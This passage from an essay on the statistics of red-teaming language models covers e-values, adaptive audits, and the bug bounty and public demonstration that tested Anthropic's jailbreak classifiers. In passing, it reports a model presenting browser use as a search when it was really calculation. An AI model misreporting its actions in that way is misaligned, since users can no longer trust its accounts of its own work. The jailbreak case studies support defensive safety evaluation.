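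A related problem arises even when developers publish everything. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) uses the term accumulation bias for the bias that arises when earlier findings determine whether researchers run another study. Each study is an unbiased sample once someone has decided to run it, and the bias arises only in the series as a whole. Suppose a developer responds to one harmful event in 3,000 prompts by hiring a sixth team to run about 1,750 more. Even if that team's work is faultless, a combined analysis that treats all six suites as planned from the start will again have an error rate of 7.6%.

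A public list of test suites, drawn up before testing, would address selective publication, because readers could ask about any suite whose results never appeared. To address accumulation bias, the developer would also have to publish its rule for commissioning more suites.

### Retesting after a patch

When a red team finds a harmful output, the developer usually changes the model and tests again. The patched model's harm rate might be lower, but might also be higher on requests the patch was not meant to affect. Clean results from the old version therefore don't count towards the new one, unless there is good reason to think the patch made nothing worse.

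Rerunning the same prompts is a useful check on the patch, but weak evidence about anything else. If the developer trained the model to refuse the three prompts it had failed on, a clean retest may show only that it now refuses those three. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how red-teamers attacked an Anthropic model guarded by classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. The researchers then built an improved version and tested it on a random tenth of the red-teamers' old queries. The attack success rate fell below the 0.5% measured against the original. The researchers caution that these results may not be fully representative, since the red-teamers had not specifically targeted the new version.

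Fresh prompts solve this problem, but repeated retesting still gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the patches do nothing and the harm rate stays at the threshold. Each retest with 3,000 new prompts then has a 5% chance of finding no harmful behaviour. A developer that keeps patching and retesting until the model passes has a 23% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 40% chance within ten.

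The remedy is to make the test stricter for each new version. The developer could allow a 2.5% error for the first version and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first version would then need 3,688 clean prompts, the second 4,380, and each further version about 693 more than the one before. These increases are modest, but the developer has to count every version it tested, including the ones it abandoned.

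### Evidence as winnings from a bet

All these corrections require some planning. E-values require less, because they remain valid when a team decides whether to continue testing as results come in. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain it as the result of a bet. Someone who doubts the null hypothesis bets $1 against it at odds that would not make money on average if it were true. If they end up with $20, either they were lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

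For the reversed null, the bettor picks a harm rate q that is below the threshold θ0, and bets on it before each trial. The result of the trial multiplies the bettor's money by

- (1 − q)/(1 − θ0) if the response is harmless
- q/θ0 if it is harmful.

These factors are likelihood ratios that compare a harm rate of q with a harm rate of θ0. If the true rate is θ0, the average factor is (1 − θ0) × (1 − q)/(1 − θ0) + θ0 × q/θ0 = (1 − q) + q = 1. If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1, because harmful responses cost the bettor money. So the bettor gains no money on average at any harm rate in the reversed null.

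By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If the probability were higher, the bettor could stop at $20 and profit on average, which is impossible with these bets. A team can therefore check the total after every prompt, stop whenever it likes, and reject the threshold rate if the total has reached $20. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure checked 100 times gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

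The choice of q determines how the bet responds to harm. With q = 0, the bettor stakes everything on the model never doing harm. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 1/0.999, so after 3,000 clean trials it is 1/0.0497, or about 20, which is the inverse of the pooled p-value. A single harmful event reduces the money to zero, where it stays however many clean trials follow.

This is why the rule "stop at the first harm or at N" did not raise the error rate. A team that treats any harm as final is making the q = 0 bet, so its upper limit after a clean run is valid whenever it stops. The error rate rises only when a team keeps testing after a harm has lost that bet and still allows the model to pass.

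With q = θ0/2, a harmful event only halves the money, but each clean trial earns less, so reaching 20 takes about 5,990 clean trials. A team unsure which bet to make can split its stake between the two. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to reach 20 with each bet.

| Bet | Clean trials needed if there is no harm | Clean trials needed if there is one harm |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 2,995 | impossible |
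| Half the stake on each | about 3,530 | about 8,760 |
| q = θ0/2 | about 5,990 | about 7,370 |

The team has to choose its bet before seeing the result. It may change q between trials, but it cannot decide after a harmful event that it had been betting on θ0/2. It also cannot turn an ordinary p-value into an e-value by taking the inverse. The simplest family of valid conversions that Vovk and Wang describe turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of at most about 2.5. The exception is an all-or-nothing bet with a p-value threshold fixed in advance. Its e-value is the inverse of the threshold if the p-value is at or below it, and zero otherwise. The q = 0 bet on 3,000 prompts is of this kind, so its e-value can reach 20.

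A bet can be valid and still need many trials. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) treats validity and speed as separate properties, and shows that the average length of a likelihood-ratio test depends on how fast the logarithm of the bettor's money grows. With q = θ0/2, the money would take about 6,950 trials on average to reach 20 for a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 19,500 for a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000. The second model would almost certainly pass eventually, whereas with q = 0 it would fail 78% of the time.

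### Combining e-values from several suites

The e-values of independent suites can be multiplied. Vovk and Wang describe the product as the counterpart of Fisher's method, and it works much better for clean suites. With q = 0, each clean suite of 600 prompts has an e-value of 1.82, so the product of all five is 20. Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.815 for the same five results.

The e-values can be multiplied even if the suites are not independent. It is enough that the suites run one after another and that each e-value is valid given everything that happened before. The second team can therefore read the first team's results before choosing its own prompts, number of trials and value of q. One benefit is what Brannath and Fischer call optional continuation. If the product falls short of 20, the teams can report it as it stands, and someone else can multiply in more evidence months later.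 In a conventional test, the researchers would have had to reserve some of their error rate for that possibility.

When the dependence between suites is unknown, their e-values can still be safely averaged, but not safely multiplied. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents being easy to combine as an important advantage of e-values over p-values. Vovk and Wang prove that no other method that treats the suites alike can do better than the average when the result is above 1. They recommend averaging when several analysts study the same public data, as red teams would if they scored the same transcripts with different judges.

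| Five clean suites of 600 prompts | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 20 | 1.8 |
| q = θ0/2 | 4.5 | 1.35 |

The average is no higher than the e-value of a single suite. This is right if the five suites are copies of one another, but far too cautious if they are independent. Five equal suites would need 14,975 clean prompts in total to bring the average to 20, still fewer than the 18,440 needed when doubling the average p-value.

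E-values do not protect against selective reporting. If one of six suites produced a harmful event under the q = 0 bet, the product of all six e-values is zero, but omitting that suite raises the product to 20. E-values also assume that the tests can detect the behaviour, so a blind spot shared by every suite remains just as serious a problem.

### How adaptive prompts change the question

A more basic problem arises when testers choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. Suppose a model does harm 1 time in 100 on one kind of request, which makes up 10% of real use, and never does harm on the rest. The harm rate in real use is then 1 in 1,000. A tester who spots the weakness and draws half the prompts from the dangerous kind will see a rate of 1 in 200, while one who avoids such requests after one bad answer will see almost no more harm.

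The e-value remains mathematically valid in both cases, but it now tests the null hypothesis that every prompt, given everything that came before, had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting harm. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least some prompts had a lower chance. The tester who avoids the weak spot can therefore reach an e-value of 20 without showing anything about the harm rate in real use.

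Hait describes a correction for testers who choose at random between known kinds of request. They may change the probabilities after every answer, as long as they set them before the next draw and never give zero probability to a kind that occurs in real use. They then weight each result by that kind's share of real use divided by the probability of choosing it. In the example, a harmful event from the dangerous kind of request counts as 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 of an event, which corrects the observed rate of 1 in 200 to the real-use rate of 1 in 1,000.

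The correction makes clean results weaker evidence. A harmful event among the ordinary requests would count as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 events, so the team has to bet more cautiously. With these probabilities, the team would need about 5,400 clean prompts to reach an e-value of 20. The method suits an automated tester much better than a human one, because nobody knows the probability that a person would have written a particular prompt.

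### A campaign as one trial

When the attacker is a human red-teamer, or a model that behaves like one, it makes more sense to count each campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, because the probes within a campaign are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting probes as trials.

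Thirty clean campaigns of a hundred probes each, counted as 30 trials, show with 95% confidence only that a campaign of this kind succeeds less than 9.5% of the time. Counting all 3,000 probes as separate trials might suggest an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If each of five teams ran one clean campaign, the limit per campaign would be 45%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean campaigns, or nearly 300,000 probes.

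These limits apply to a campaign's success rate rather than to the average harm rate over a list of prompts. The success rate depends on how long the campaign lasts and how skilled the attacker is, so a limit from hundred-probe campaigns does not apply to thousand-probe ones. But a campaign's success rate is often closer to what a developer wants to know about a determined attacker.

### The model's null and the auditor's null

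Zhou and colleagues offer another way to analyse adaptive tests, which they call audits. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a target. At each step, the auditor picks a group that might be a failure mode, draws a random input from it and scores the system's answer. The auditor may use any strategy and stop at any time.

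They then test two null hypotheses side by side. The model's null is that the system has no failure modes, so rejecting it shows that the system is flawed. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within m observations and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed the audit, so the auditor's null serves as the reversed null here.

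The audit computes a separate e-value for each null and ends when either reaches 20. It needs no correction for running two tests, because the two nulls cannot both be true. It can produce evidence of a flaw at any point, but evidence of a pass only after it has used its whole budget.

To prove this, suppose one auditor finds no failure mode in the first m − 1 observations and never will. A second auditor makes the same choices up to that point, but finds a failure mode on observation m and keeps testing it. The auditor's null is false in the first case and true in the second. Both auditors see the same kind of data before observation m, so a clean record up to then cannot rule out that the auditor is about to find a failure mode. Any test that passes the system early in the first case would pass it equally often in the second, where passing is an error. A test that keeps its error rate at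 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a system early, which makes it useless.

Even a completed pass shows only that the auditor did not settle on failing groups, since at least one group chosen after the budget was spent met the target. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that existed, a pass also means there are none, but only as the budget grows without limit. They warn against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak.

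Their experiments show why. In one, they simulated a system's right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions, with a target accuracy of 85%. In the flawed versions, the system did badly on chemistry, with an accuracy of 25% to 40% in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. They repeated each audit 100 times, with at most 250 observations per run.

An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could detect it after as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who learned as they went needed more, but did much better than auditors with a plan fixed in advance, who often missed the weakness and passed a flawed system. Zhou and colleagues note that these passes are mathematically correct, because the system did pass those particular audits, but that readers could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness. When the system had no flaw, every kind of auditor usually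 passed it, and the better auditors took longer.

The other experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% target. The adaptive auditor was not given each input's category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best adaptive method detected the problem more often than the other adaptive methods, and with fewer observations.

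In both experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs, so rare harms would mostly go undetected. Suppose a model does harm on 1 in 1,000 inputs, all within a single group that makes up 5% of inputs. The model would still respond harmlessly to 98% of the inputs in that group, far above the targets of 83% and 85%. The method allows smaller groups and stricter targets, but an auditor would then have to find a much smaller group and collect far more observations to show that the model misses the target there.

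Red-teamers also usually write their own prompts instead of drawing them from a known population. Zhou and colleagues say that the result then describes the inputs the auditor can generate. Failing to find a failure mode among those inputs does not mean that none exists.

### Anthropic's bug bounty and public demonstration

In 2025, Anthropic published the results of two large adaptive tests of its classifiers. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, which paid up to $15,000 for a successful report on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

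None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions across all their reports. But the guarded system was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive for normal use.

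One report at first appeared to succeed. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in deploying the system and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable if the claim concerns only the classifiers, but if it concerns the whole system attackers would face, the report counts against that system.

A participant's fiftieth hour builds on the previous 49, so the hours are not independent trials. Counting each active participant as one trial instead gives 183. If participants worked independently and had similar chances of finding a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 1.6%, or about 1 in 62. Even after thousands of hours without a success, a few participants in a larger group could therefore still succeed.

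The public demonstration that followed produced such a success. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five of the seven planned days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another was a borderline case.

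If each participant had a 1 in 339 chance of success, a bounty with 183 participants would find nothing 58% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the demonstration used different questions and gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get. The denominator is also debatable, because the 339 were only those who had passed at least one question, out of 13,960 people who tried the system. Still, the two results are compatible. The demonstration refuted only the stronger conclusion that no universal jailbreak existed, not the bounty's upper limit.

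The late successes also show why it is risky to assume a constant harm rate during an adaptive test, since the result would have been clean if the demonstration had ended after five days. Attackers learn, so five days without a success are weaker evidence about the sixth day than five clean suites are about another suite of the same kind.

Anthropic has since built a new version of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Adding the earlier hours to these would be a mistake, because the earlier red-teamers attacked a different system.

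## Harm rates too low to test by counting

Even if the five teams meet every condition for pooling their results, 3,000 clean prompts exclude only harm rates above about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. To exclude rates above 1 in a million at the same confidence, the teams would need about 3 million clean prompts, or 600,000 each. If one prompt produced a harmful output, they would need about 4.7 million prompts in total.

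Even if only 1 in a million such requests gets a harmful answer, a product that receives a million of them a day would give about one harmful answer a day, which may be too many if the harm is severe.

Few teams could run such a test well. Paraphrases add little, so they would need hundreds of thousands of unrelated requests. They would also have to check the judge's flags, because 3 million harmless answers would produce about 18,000 false flags at the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate in the comparison by Wan and colleagues.

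### The lowest rate within a testing budget

Kaur gives a formula for the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can still provide a chosen strength of evidence:

lowest rate ≈ −ln τ / (N_max × (1 − r)).

N_max is the largest number of roughly independent trials that the testers can run. The ratio r is the harm rate of a safe model divided by that of an unsafe one. The standard of evidence, τ, is the factor by which a clean result must multiply the odds that the model is unsafe, so τ = 0.5 means halving them. N clean trials multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is about e^(−Nθ(1−r)), and setting this equal to τ gives the formula for the boundary.

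For 100,000 trials, with r and τ both 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. This standard is lenient, because a clean result at that rate would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 33%. The table gives the boundary for 100,000 trials under stricter standards, and for a safe model that never does harm.

| Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe | Safe model has half the unsafe rate | Safe model never does harm |
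|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 144,000 |
| 20-fold | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 33,400 |
| 100-fold | 1 in 10,900 | 1 in 21,700 |

Kaur also audited eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough for a clean run to exclude a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but none is large enough to exclude 1 in 1,000. The largest would need about 1,400 times as many prompts to exclude 1 in a million.

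Kaur assumed the harm rates, so the audit measures only the size of the suites. Two of the eight suites do not try to elicit harm. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. A clean run on either would provide little evidence about harmful outputs, however large the suite.

For harms below the boundary, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to state what other evidence they rely on. Testers could also make each trial more informative, for example by counting milder outputs, or near misses, as well. If near misses are at least 100 times as common as the severe harm, a test of 30,000 prompts without a near miss would exclude a severe rate of 1 in a million. The weak point is the factor of 100, which the testers would have to justify for this particular model.

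### Life-critical software and prior evidence

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand machines. In 1993 Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical test could feasibly demonstrate reliability at this level. They also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, because these models also need too much testing.

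Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with a prior, meaning what someone believed before the test. With a prior that favours no particular failure rate, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the prior treats every harm rate as equally likely, the chance that the next M trials are clean after N clean ones is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). After the five clean suites, the chance of another 3,000 clean answers is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.3%.

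Stronger prior evidence can lower the upper limit, but most of the assurance then comes from that evidence. If the prior evidence is equivalent to M clean trials, the 95% upper limit after N more clean trials is about 3/(M + N). For the limit to reach 1 in a million with the five suites, the prior evidence would have to be equivalent to about 2.99 million clean trials, and the red-team trials would make up 0.1% of the total.

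Prior evidence might be an earlier model's long record of safe use, which helps only if the new model is no worse. It might also be an argument that the model cannot do the harm at all, perhaps because it lacks some essential knowledge. Such an argument could be convincing, but ordinary red-teaming barely tests it. Someone who thinks harm rates of zero and 1 in a million are equally likely would raise the probability of zero only from 50% to 50.07% after 3,000 prompts produced no harm.

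### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get many more trials from deployment simulation, in which the new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI compared the simulated rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates it measured after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

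One of these errors was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

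They also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was more useful when behaviour changed, doing better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set a higher detection threshold in advance, about 1 in 33,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a million simulated conversations.

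The method estimates the rate of misbehaviour per reply in ordinary use. A zero result is an actual count, so it gives an upper limit on the rate in the replayed conversations. This limit differs from the smoothed rate that Williams and colleagues use to compare forecasts, which is (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K events in N replies. With no events in 100,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 1 in 200,000, but the 95% upper limit is 1 in 33,000. If the simulation also made the behaviour 21 times rarer than it is in real use, the upper limit for real use would be about 1 in 1,600.

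An analyst can combine these counts with red-team counts, but it is better to weight each kind of request by its share of real use, as with suites of different sizes, than to simply pool them. Adding 3,000 clean attack prompts to 100,000 clean conversations would lower the pooled limit by only 3%, and the result would give almost no information about attacks. With weighting, the conversations determine the overall limit if attacks like those in the suites make up less than about 3% of real use. If such attacks make up 10%, the suites determine the limit, which is 1 in 10,000.

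### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tries to reach lower rates by drawing responses from a model that does harm more often, then correcting for the difference. For one fixed prompt, let f(x) be the probability that the target model gives response x, and g(x) the probability that an altered, less safe model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws k responses from the altered model and calculates

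estimate of θ = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × f(x)/g(x) over the k responses.

The weight f(x)/g(x) corrects for how much more often the altered model gives each response. Suppose the target gives a harmful response once in 10,000 responses, and the altered model makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. In 500 responses, the altered model would give about 50 harmful ones. Each would count as 1/1,000 of an event, so the estimate would be 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 responses from the target itself, the tester would probably see no harmful ones.

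*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling with altered models, made by shifting the target's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. The researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside red teams often lack.

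The ordinary samples also show that one response reveals little about a prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, the judge scored its answers to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74.0% of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests that received only harmless answers.

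In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much lower rates by training the altered model's weights. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

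These events were far simpler than harmful behaviour. Most consisted of a particular word or word fragment appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens, the units of text that a model generates. The researchers chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately by another method. The larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. When an event required three words in a fixed order, the gain including training was at most 35-fold, and ordinary sampling was more efficient for the most common such event. The results show that importance sampling can work at 1 in a billion, but they do not yet show that it can at that rate for sabotage or weapons advice.

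### Why an importance sampler's zero gives no upper limit

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the target can. Even then, a typical estimate can be far too low. Suppose the target produces two kinds of harmful response, each once in 10,000 responses. The altered model produces the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million responses. In a run of 1,000 samples, the first kind appears about 100 times and gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true combined rate. The second kind appears in only about one run in a thousand, so almost every run misses half the harm. When it does appear, it adds 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many runs up to the true rate.

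If the altered model never does harm, the estimate is zero and gives no upper limit on the target's rate. The target may do no harm, or the alteration may have promoted the wrong kind of response. Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.0 for a request to Qwen2.5-7B about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 0.14 for a paraphrase that asked for ways to "degrade" someone. The first estimate may have been correct, since the prompts were different, but it was clearly not a guide to the rates for similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling, they also left out every request for which 10,000 samples had produced no harm, so they did not test the method on clean results.

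To set an upper limit on the target's harm rate, a tester would have to prove that the altered model makes every harmful response at least A times as likely as the target does. After k clean responses from the altered model, the 95% upper limit would then be about 3/(Ak). If A were 1,000, then 3,000 clean responses would rule out rates above about 1 in a million. But the proof would have to cover harmful responses that nobody has seen, and Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot certify this.

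Without such a proof, an analyst cannot add clean responses from an altered model to a pooled count. Non-zero estimates are easier to use, because averaging them over all the prompts in a suite estimates the suite's harm rate. For a rare behaviour, this average can be much more precise than an estimate from one response per prompt.

### Sampling in stages

Other methods approach a rare event in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an altered one. They regularly shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a staged method to a model's internal activations instead of its text. Its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that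 a fitted distribution matches the real activations.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only sending prompts and reading answers. The tester scores each answer for severity, keeps the most severe fraction, generates new prompts similar to the ones that produced it, and repeats. The product of the fractions estimates the probability of reaching the most severe level. If the tester keeps the top tenth four times, and 30 of the next 100 answers reach that level, the estimate is 0.1^4 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000.

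The researchers applied this method to unusually long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, built by converting random numbers into strings of words and word fragments. They say the results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment, so the results do not belong in a pooled count with red-team prompts. A run that stalls before reaching the target severity also gives no upper limit on the harm rate, because a model might do serious harm without ever producing the milder versions that guide the search.

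### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast how a model will behave over many more prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest p rises with the number of prompts, and extrapolate.

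The forecast assumes that the tail of the distribution, the part with the riskiest prompts, has a shape known as a Gumbel tail. This means that −ln(−ln p), where p is the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

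In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, so they could measure very small probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear.

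When they instead sampled whole answers, they needed some prompts to produce the behaviour. If none do, there is no line to extrapolate, and the zero count cannot be used as a forecast. The assumed shape can also be wrong. If 1 prompt in 100,000 belongs to a separate and very dangerous group, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, in which case the fitted line will be the same as if the group did not exist.

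The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. An analyst can report such a forecast beside an upper limit from red-teaming, but has no valid way to combine the two into one p-value.

### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues, whose two-sided limits for a single prompt came up earlier, also developed a method for proving a lower bound on the harm rate. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The method searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true harm rate for that prompt must be at least this total,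 even if the search was poor, because any harmful answers it missed would only raise the rate.

One experiment used a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers, which left an interval for the harm rate from zero to about 10%. At one setting, the tree search proved a lower bound of 1.3 in a million. This rules out any rate below 1 in a million, including zero, but only for that prompt and setting. The proof also depends on the judge's labels being correct, and in several experiments the judge only looked for certain words.

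A lower bound of zero means only that the search found no harmful answers. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 about making an explosive, the bound was zero at the least random setting and at most about 1 in 33 trillion at the others. These results could come from a model that almost never does harm or from one that often does so on branches the search missed. Proving an upper limit of 1 in a million in the same way would require finding harmless answers that together account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. This is infeasible for ordinary prompts because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

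Lower bounds can still complement red-team counts. If the bank-robbery prompt were one of the 3,000 in the running example, the average harm rate over those prompts would be at least 1.3 in a million divided by 3,000, or about 1 in 2.2 billion. The clean run would still put the upper limit at about 1 in 1,000. Together, the two results would rule out a rate of zero but leave a range of more than six orders of magnitude.
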